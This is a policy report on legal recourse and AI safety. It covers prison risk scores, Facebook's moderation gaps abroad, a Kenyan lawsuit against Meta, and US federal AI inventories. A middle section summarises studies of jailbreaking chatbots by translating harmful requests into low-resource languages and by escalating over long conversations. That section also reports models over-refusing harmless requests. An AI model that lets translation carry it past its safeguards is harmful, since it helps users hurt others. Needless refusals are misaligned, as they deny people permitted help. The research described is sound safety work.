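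Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*, reports that ICE has asked companies about software that would use recorded calls to build voice profiles of detainees and the people they phone. Those on the other end of a call may never learn if the software matches their voice to the wrong person. ICE has not yet bought the system or decided how long it would keep the profiles.

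### How the government found its own mistake

The federal prison system's risk score, PATTERN, estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018. The score places each prisoner in one of four categories, from minimum to high risk. Prisoners can earn credits by taking courses or working, but generally only those in the two lowest categories can use them to leave prison early.

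In December 2021 the Justice Department published a review by outside researchers, who had found errors in PATTERN's scoring. NPR reported the next month that about 14,000 people, nearly a tenth of the federal prison population, were in the wrong category. The department corrected the scoring in a new version. The researchers also found that PATTERN tended to overestimate reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners, and the new version did not fix this.

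No prisoner could realistically have found these errors. The scoring rules are public, so he could check whether he had received the right points for his age or record, but he would have needed everyone else's data to discover that the tool was misclassifying thousands of people. The researchers had that data because the First Step Act requires the department to test the tool every year and publish the results.

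PATTERN therefore shows that a government can test its systems even when victims cannot sue. Congress, with support from both parties, required the testing in the First Step Act. Defendants scored by private companies' tools have had less protection. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing if it came with written warnings, even though the company kept its method secret.

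### The case for the tools

Prisons are dangerous, and their staff have good reasons to want help. LEO says prisoners sometimes force others to give up their PINs. It also sells software that monitors camera feeds for fights, falls and signs of self-harm. Delinia Lewis, an associate warden in California, told The Marshall Project that her state is losing staff at a record rate. She hopes AI can take over dangerous routine work, and she is starting a company to sell prison robots. In 2025, Britain's Ministry of Justice announced an "AI violence predictor" that uses information such as a prisoner's age and past involvement in violence. If tools like these worked, prisoners would benefit most, since they are the most likely victims of an attack.

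The vendors have published little evidence that their systems work. LEO's estimates for its camera software cover staff hours saved, not assaults prevented. There is some evidence that free phone calls, a cheaper method, reduce violence. The analysis that Filter reported found this effect using data from six prison systems and 17 local jails that offer free calls. Those prisons and jails may have been making other improvements at the same time, so the calls may not explain the whole reduction.

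The risk of being sued also gives staff a reason to act on weak alerts, even if most are false. A prisoner can sue officials who knew of a serious risk that someone would attack him and ignored it, and an unanswered alert would help prove that they knew. A prisoner whom the software wrongly flags has a much weaker claim, because he usually has no physical injury.

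## Safety tests across languages and countries: foreign users

Unlike a prisoner, someone in Ethiopia who uses an American chatbot or social network can stop whenever she likes, but she will find it hard to sue if the product harms her. The company's staff, records and money are mostly in the United States, and an American lawyer costs far more than most Ethiopians can pay. She has probably accepted terms that send disputes to an American court, and since *Cisco v. Doe* she cannot rely on international law there. Ethiopia's regulator could intervene, but a company with no local office or assets may ignore it. The EU's new product liability rules will soon make it easier for people there to sue.

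Courts and regulators in poorer countries can sometimes enforce the law against foreign technology companies. Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, $220 million in 2024. In September 2026 a Lagos judge held that Meta's contract with its users gave it no legal basis for profiling Nigerians to target advertising. The judge ordered Meta to pay $100,000 and gave it eight weeks to comply, according to *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026). That sum is tiny for Meta, but changing how it profiles users in a country as large as Nigeria could cost it more.

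### What Facebook spent on moderation

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had used Facebook to spread hatred of them. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two post reviewers who spoke Burmese. The company admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough.

Documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, show that Facebook focused its work against misinformation on the United States. In 2020, 84% of this work went to the United States and 16% to the "Rest of World", including India and France, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. Ranking Digital Rights (2021) puts the American share of the budget at 87%. National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cites a report in *The Atlantic* that 13% of the staff hours went to other countries, which had 90% of the users.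 By those figures, Facebook spent about 60 times as many hours per American user as per user elsewhere. Facebook objected that such figures left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked abroad.

Small markets explain part of the gap in spending per user. The United States and Canada brought in a little under half of Facebook's revenue in 2020, so a user there generated roughly seven times as much revenue as the average user elsewhere. If Facebook had spent in proportion to revenue, it would have spent about seven times as much on each of those users.

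Missing legal recourse is a poor explanation for the rest of the gap in protection, because Americans could hardly sue over these posts either. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Rohingya refugees who sued in California in 2021 asked the court to apply Burmese law to avoid Section 230. But Americans had Congress, a large press and a presidential election that Facebook did not want to be blamed for disrupting. Political pressure probably explains most of their extra protection.

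Facebook also ranked countries by how much attention they would get. It began developing its approach to "at-risk countries" in 2019, according to Platformer's *The tier list*. The United States, Brazil and India were in the top tier, and Germany, Iran, Israel and Italy were in the next, Business Insider India reported. About 30 countries received extra resources. The ranking didn't follow legal rights, since India and Brazil came above Germany, or revenue, since Iran's government blocks Facebook. A high rank did not guarantee good moderation either. The Logic lists shortfalls in Hindi and Bengali, both spoken in India, alongside those in Amharic, Oromo and Burmese.

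Facebook replied that it was spending on technology to curb hate speech in many languages. It is hard to tell whether the gap has narrowed since, because the 2021 figures came from a leak. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would drop its fact-checkers in the United States, which would narrow the gap by protecting Americans less.

### The Kenyan case over Ethiopia

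In late 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, Facebook posts identified the chemistry professor Meareg Amare as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the rebels. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. In 2025, a Kenyan court agreed to hear a case against Meta brought by his son, Abrham Meareg, and two other petitioners. One is Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who says false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. The other is the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. The petitioners want Meta to set up two funds for victims, worth £1.8 billion in total, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

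*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that nearly a year before the war in Ethiopia, a United Nations expert urged social media companies to set up fast channels for reporting dangerous posts there. Meta did recruit local "trusted partners" to report such posts, but Ethiopian partners complained that Meta was slow to act. One said Facebook staff had told them they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts because removals would hurt its engagement metrics. If that is right, Facebook had a feedback channel, but acting on the reports would have cost it money.

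Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company that isn't registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms required the dispute to be heard in the United States. Mwananchi, a Tanzanian newspaper, reported that the terms specified Delaware. In April 2025 Judge Lawrence Mugambi rejected both arguments and ruled that Kenya had jurisdiction because moderators were reviewing Facebook content at a centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case in December 2022. He also sent the case to a bench of several judges because it raised new and complex questions, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). Amnesty International USA reported that Meta asked for permission to appeal.

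The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026. Nearly four years after the petitioners filed, no judge has decided whether Meta did anything wrong, and the truce that ended the war has since collapsed.

A win would give foreign users a route to compensation that hardly existed before. But because the ruling on jurisdiction depended on the moderation centre, it could also discourage safety investment. Meta told the court that Sama, the contractor that ran the centre, stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the petitioners filed. If hiring moderators in a country exposes a company to lawsuits there, the company has a reason to hire them elsewhere, where fewer people may speak the first country's languages. Gathimba writes that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side.

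### The same request in different languages

Facebook had to pay for moderation in each language separately, whereas a chatbot company trains one model for all of them. Researchers can test how well the model's safeguards work across languages by translating a harmful request and counting the unsafe answers.

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into languages with little online text. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

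For the leading models, this gap has mostly closed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail, a well-known test from that period, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 responses in ten languages. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in Bengali, Javanese and Swahili, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Three models account for the whole difference: Llama 3.1 8B (a gap of 17.4 percentage points), EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (9.4) and Mistral Large 3 (8.8). The gaps for the other ten average about zero. All the OpenAI and Anthropic models had gaps of half a point or less. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did 2.8 points worse in the less-resourced languages, although the paper's summary puts its gap within one point.

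A newer test had similar results. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) used 670 requests in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores across all four. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), a study from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, tested 47 translated requests on seven older commercial models. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. In 2023, other researchers had recorded a rate of 83% in Swahili for an OpenAI model. Long conversations that slowly worked toward a harmful request succeeded far more often, but they also succeeded 53 to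 84% of the time in English.

A low attack success rate in a language can also mean that the model didn't understand the request. When Marx and Dunaiski used machine translation in the long conversations, Zulu and Xhosa seemed safer than English, partly because the models often replied with nonsense. When native speakers improved the wording and adapted to the replies, the success rate rose by about 12 points in both languages. Lee and colleagues found that some models were overcautious in Korean, refusing up to about twice as many harmless requests as in English.

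Smaller and older models are still less safe in some other languages than in English. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests but gave 35 to the same requests in five other languages, a rate of 9.3%. These models are cheap or free, so local developers in poorer countries may well build on them.

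Most of these tests check whether the model will help a user hurt somebody, and the victim could live anywhere. An American criminal can translate a request into Zulu as easily as a South African can, so companies had good reason to close this gap even if they cared only about Americans. They have less reason to fix bad medical advice in Hausa, which mostly harms Hausa speakers, and tests of harmful requests wouldn't detect it.

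Laboratories publish some information in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and testing. An Anthropic system card from early 2026 has a section on factual honesty in several languages, which is closer to what a foreign user needs to know. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* scores how well four of its models work in each language, with results from 94.0 to 99.2% in Swahili and from 87.0 to 98.5% in Yoruba. These scores measure ability, and the weakest model has the biggest gap between the two languages. A table of unsafe or wrong advice by language would be more useful, because an overall failure rate can hide poor results in one language. For example, if 5% of test requests were in Yoruba and a model failed on 20% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be under 2%.

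### Estonian and Maltese, Amharic and Hausa

If legal recourse drives safety, models should be safer in Estonian and Maltese than in Amharic and Hausa. Estonia and Malta are small but belong to the EU, which has strong consumer and data protection laws. Tens of millions of people speak Amharic or Hausa, mostly in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Niger, where suing an American company is much harder. If companies care mainly about the number of potential users, models should instead be safer in Amharic and Hausa.

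In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used 60 languages to test eight open models, which anyone can download and run. They replaced the dangerous words in 200 harmful English requests with blanks and translated the rest. They then filled the blanks in each language with either general terms or details such as the names of local groups and institutions. Another AI model judged the answers.

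| Language | Unsafe answers, translated requests (average of eight models) | Unsafe answers, requests with local details (average of eight models) | Unsafe answers, translated requests (Llama 3.3 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.4% | not tested | 8.0% |
| Estonian | 6.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Maltese | 6.8% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Irish | 7.0% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Amharic | 5.3% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| Hausa | 8.8% | 16.4% | 11.0% |
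| Yoruba | 9.4% | 10.8% | 16.0% |

With translated requests, the law seems to make little difference. Amharic had the lowest rate of unsafe answers among the six smaller or less-resourced languages, and Estonian and Maltese were only slightly safer than Hausa. The gap was wider when requests included local details, with unsafe answers about three and a half times as common in Hausa as in Estonian or Maltese. This result best fits the prediction, but Amharic doesn't follow the pattern, and the result is based on fewer requests, about 170 per language on average.

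The legal explanation fits individual models even less well. Llama 3.3 70B was much safer in the three small European languages than in the African ones, but it gave unsafe answers to 14.5% of requests in Japanese, even though Japan has a rich economy, working courts and plenty of online text. The Swiss model Apertus 70B gave unsafe answers most often in Hungarian (24.0% of requests) and Croatian (21.5%), both official EU languages, compared with only 9.6% in Hausa.

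The comparison is a weak test of whether legal recourse affects safety, because Estonians also had few practical ways to sue these developers. The EU's new liability rules did not yet apply, and a person harmed by a free model may not know who made it. A better test would use commercial chatbots, whose makers have paying customers in Europe and more to lose in court. No published comparison of those chatbots seems to cover Estonian, Maltese, Amharic and Hausa.

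Scarce training data explains some of the differences. Swahili makes up only 0.0095% of a large collection of web pages that researchers use to measure this, and Xhosa 0.0007%. Anthropic has said that some languages have "far more data than others", according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. Models tend to be less safe in languages in which they are less accurate. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found a correlation of −0.70 between models' general accuracy in a language and their rate of unsafe answers. Accuracy can't explain all the differences, though, since English was one of the least safe languages for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in the same study.

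Developers can also generate the safety data they lack. Neuwinger and colleagues used AI to turn 2,500 English requests into more than a million training examples in 44 languages. Training Olmo 3 7B on them cut its unsafe answers across languages from 21.5% to 2.9%. The model also got worse at mathematics and refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%. Apertus 8B got worse at mathematics too, but it refused fewer harmless requests after the training, so the extra refusals aren't inevitable. If a small university team can do this, a large company can't blame a wide safety gap between languages entirely on scarce data.

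### When safety work at home protects people abroad

In the theoretical example of a face-matching model used on two groups, the group that could not sue suffered much less harm when it shared a model with people who could. The same should apply to chatbots. If American lawsuits push a company to train its model more carefully, an Ethiopian user gets the improved model too.

How much safety training in some languages protects speakers of others depends on how well it carries over. Neuwinger and colleagues found that their training improved results in 16 languages it had not included by nearly as much as in the 44 it had. Training mainly in English seems to carry over less reliably. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of requests in English but 13.7% on average in other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the activity inside models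 that accompanies refusals. Harmful requests in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi usually produced less than 10% as much of this activity as they did in English. The near-zero gaps in the best commercial models may therefore reflect deliberate multilingual work as well as spillover.

The contrast with Facebook still fits the theory. A moderator who reads Amharic helps almost nobody outside Ethiopia, so Facebook had to decide for each country whether moderators were worth the expense. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in English and twenty other languages will often refuse it in Amharic at no extra cost. This doesn't prove that the threat of lawsuits motivated the original training, because companies also worry about regulators and their reputations.

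Companies can still limit other protections to countries where people can sue. Meta has agreed to pay $18 billion to settle American claims over addictive products, according to Enikos' *Τι σηματοδοτεί ο συμβιβασμός της Meta στις ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek news report. If Meta redesigns its products for everyone, users in Ethiopia will benefit from a settlement they had no part in, but it could change only the American version. Chatbot companies have the same choice about age checks, human support staff and links to crisis helplines, which they have to arrange country by country.

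## Official inventories: how much testing government agencies report

Wrongful arrests and reversed fraud findings suggest where an agency spent too little on safety, but not how much it spent. The US government publishes inventories that come closer to showing this. Every year, most federal agencies have to list the AI systems they use, and the latest lists have entries for the safeguards on each risky system. The lists contain no safety budgets, and every agency describes its own work, but they cover veterans' hospitals, federal prisons and immigration enforcement in roughly the same format.

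### The rules for high-impact AI

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21. Its safety requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including face recognition by law enforcement, risk scores for immigrants and prisoners, benefit fraud detection, and medical diagnosis.

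An agency must test such a system before using it, even if the vendor keeps the model secret. In that case, the agency can query the system and check the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight and take feedback from the public. People affected should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate".

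Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer has to renew each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

M-25-21 does little for most of the people in this report. It does not cover national security systems, which by law include those used for command and control of military forces, so targeting software such as Maven probably falls outside it. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards, and the Department of Defense does not have to list its individual systems. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, while states run unemployment insurance and decide who gets food stamps. Its definition of AI also excludes software that only follows human-written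 rules. Both MiDAS and Robodebt worked largely that way, so a federal agency could probably run a similar system without meeting the memorandum's requirements.

### Counting the safeguards

Agencies reported 3,611 systems for 2025 and labelled 445 of them high-impact. In OMB's combined file, agencies gave answers in their own words. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorts those answers into a few categories.

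| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Human fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Route of appeal | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Fewer than 4% of the high-impact systems had an established route of appeal, but that figure probably makes the agencies look worse than they are. An agency that left the answer blank may still have set up a route. The data also include systems not yet in use, which can't have produced a decision to appeal. Among the 128 systems with an answer about appeals, one in eight had a route in place. Even that share may be low, because many agencies answered before the deadline.

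The blanks can be misleading. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 215 of the 445 systems, and at least 87 of the blanks on appeals must be the VA's, even if every other agency left all its entries blank. Yet the VA filled in all nine compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. So many of the blanks in the combined file probably either are for systems not yet in use or predate the VA's update.

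Even the total number of systems is hard to interpret. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports an increase of nearly 70%. NASA's reported total rose from 18 systems to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects.

### Veterans, immigrants and prisoners

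Unlike active-duty troops in military hospitals, veterans can sue the government over careless treatment in VA hospitals. If legal recourse leads agencies to invest more in safety, the VA should have more safeguards than the agencies that deal with immigrants and prisoners.

It did at the deadline, at least on paper. The VA also moved four high-impact systems out of use, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Justice Department had published no update when FedScoop checked in April. FedScoop reported that in January the FBI had not completed the required practices for any of its high-impact systems, although all were already in use. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* counts nine of them. In DHS's inventory, ICE marked every safeguard for Mobile Fortify as in progress, and its answer about training officers is identical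 to its answer about monitoring.

Federal prisons are harder to assess because the published count of 114 high-impact systems covers the whole Justice Department. The department's entries can also be confusing. According to FedScoop, its inventory describes PATTERN, the risk score for federal prisoners, as agentic AI in use since July 2025, but outside researchers had found errors in PATTERN's scoring by 2021. The entry may refer to a new version, but if it doesn't, the date is wrong by years.

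Taxpayers have good legal recourse because they can dispute a tax bill in court. They are a poor comparison here, though, because the Treasury, which includes the tax agency, labels only 4 of its 129 systems high-impact.

The gap between the VA and DHS fits the theory, but it could have several other causes. Most AI that reads medical images needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before a company can sell it, so the VA could often start from tests the FDA had required. Veterans also have strong lobby groups and many supporters in Congress. DHS was working through a long partial government shutdown when the deadline passed, though Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, because people had known the deadline was coming.

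The departments of Transportation and Commerce had not published their overdue updates either, but they fit the theory less well because they deal mostly with people and companies that can afford lawyers.

### Changing the label

An agency can comply with M-25-21 by testing a system or by deciding that the system isn't high-impact, which takes much less work. Agencies listed 110 systems that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Many argued that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this criterion is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, said it is much easier to tell whether AI was part of a decision than whether it was a principal basis for one.

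According to Just Security, DHS seems to have decided under the earlier rules that many tools did not affect rights as long as a person reviewed their output. By that reasoning, Mobile Fortify might not count as affecting rights either, since an officer looks at every match. M-25-21 says a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but it lets the agency decide whether a particular system is high-impact.

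The share of AI systems labeled high-impact varies so much between departments that they can't all be using the same standard. The VA labels 59% of its systems high-impact and DHS 23%. The Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare and has more AI systems than any other agency, labels 2 out of 447. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

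When DHS finally updated its inventory in July, it removed some entries describing safeguards. CBP decided that an app travellers use to verify their identity was no longer high-impact. FedScoop reported that CBP gave no reason and erased the app's safeguard entries. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status and deleted its entries too, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025 and pilots are supposed to be limited in scale and duration. DHS moved a Transportation Security Administration screening tool the other way and described its safeguards, but said that an appeal process did not apply, even though the tool might affect whether somebody can fly.

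Carelessness, or a wish for less paperwork, explains these changes at least as well as the idea that DHS was hiding poor safeguards only from people who couldn't complain. An app for travellers doesn't fit that explanation well.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify their use of ordinary commercial AI without listing each case, unless the use is high-impact. Agencies also withheld details of 24 systems, and the Justice Department (2025) says it withholds some information for law enforcement reasons.

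### Audits, and the Dutch register

Auditors have mostly checked whether agencies completed their inventories properly. In 2023 GAO found that 15 of the 20 inventories it examined had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two listed systems that turned out not to be AI. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than three years after Congress required inventories by law, FedScoop reported. It listed no high-impact systems. In September the agency's inspector general said that it needed to classify such systems better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). These audits are useful, but checking an inventory for mistakes doesn't measure how often a system fails, as running a face-matching model on test photographs would.

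The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Each entry describes what an algorithm does and how the agency uses it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of these were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. No law required them to register systems at the time, and some of the systems were still experiments. But with so few systems listed, a claimant could not rely on the register to find out whether one had been used on her.

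The Dutch audit also gives some idea of what the American inventories may leave out. The auditors found the missing systems by asking the same organisations that had failed to register them, so even the count of 433 could be too low.

### Whether administrative rules can replace lawsuits

Unlike lawsuits, rules like these can protect people who never find out that software was involved. They have also lasted better than some other policies. M-25-21 kept many of the practices in the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, whereas DHS dropped its face recognition directive within weeks of the change of president.

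Enforcement is the weak point. Each agency's chief AI officer must both oversee compliance and promote the use of AI. OMB can ask for evidence of compliance, but it has also told agencies to adopt AI faster. The only stated consequence of a breach is that the agency must stop using the system. DHS published its entries three months late, and nobody outside the department seems to have made it switch anything off in the meantime, though it may have done the work on time without publishing it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that there should be "pretty big questions" about those months.

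Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, DHS's chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). One of those bans covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. In the same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, including M-25-21, but M-25-21 doesn't ban mass monitoring. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has failed to meet even the current administration's minimal standards of transparency.

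Human review also depends on an agency's budget. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that a Department of Agriculture official used that word after the department lost staff. An order to review every decision achieves little if an agency has lost the people who would do it. An agency that expected to pay for its mistakes might try harder to keep those people, but it doesn't set its own budget.

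A harmed person can't directly enforce M-25-21, which, according to a footnote, "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If an immigration officer detains someone because of a system that ICE never tested, that person can send feedback, and can appeal if ICE has set up an appeal process. But they can't ask a judge to order the test based on the memorandum alone.

She might be able to use it indirectly. Under *Berkovitz*, the government loses its immunity for policy choices when officials skip a step their own rules require, and M-25-21 says agencies "must" test high-impact systems before use. If ICE had done no testing and had no waiver, her lawyer could argue that it had no policy choice for the immunity to protect. The government would reply that the memorandum lets each agency decide what kind of testing is enough. She would also need a claim that state law would allow against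 a private company for the same carelessness. No court seems to have decided the point. If one agreed with her, a blank entry under testing could become evidence against the agency.
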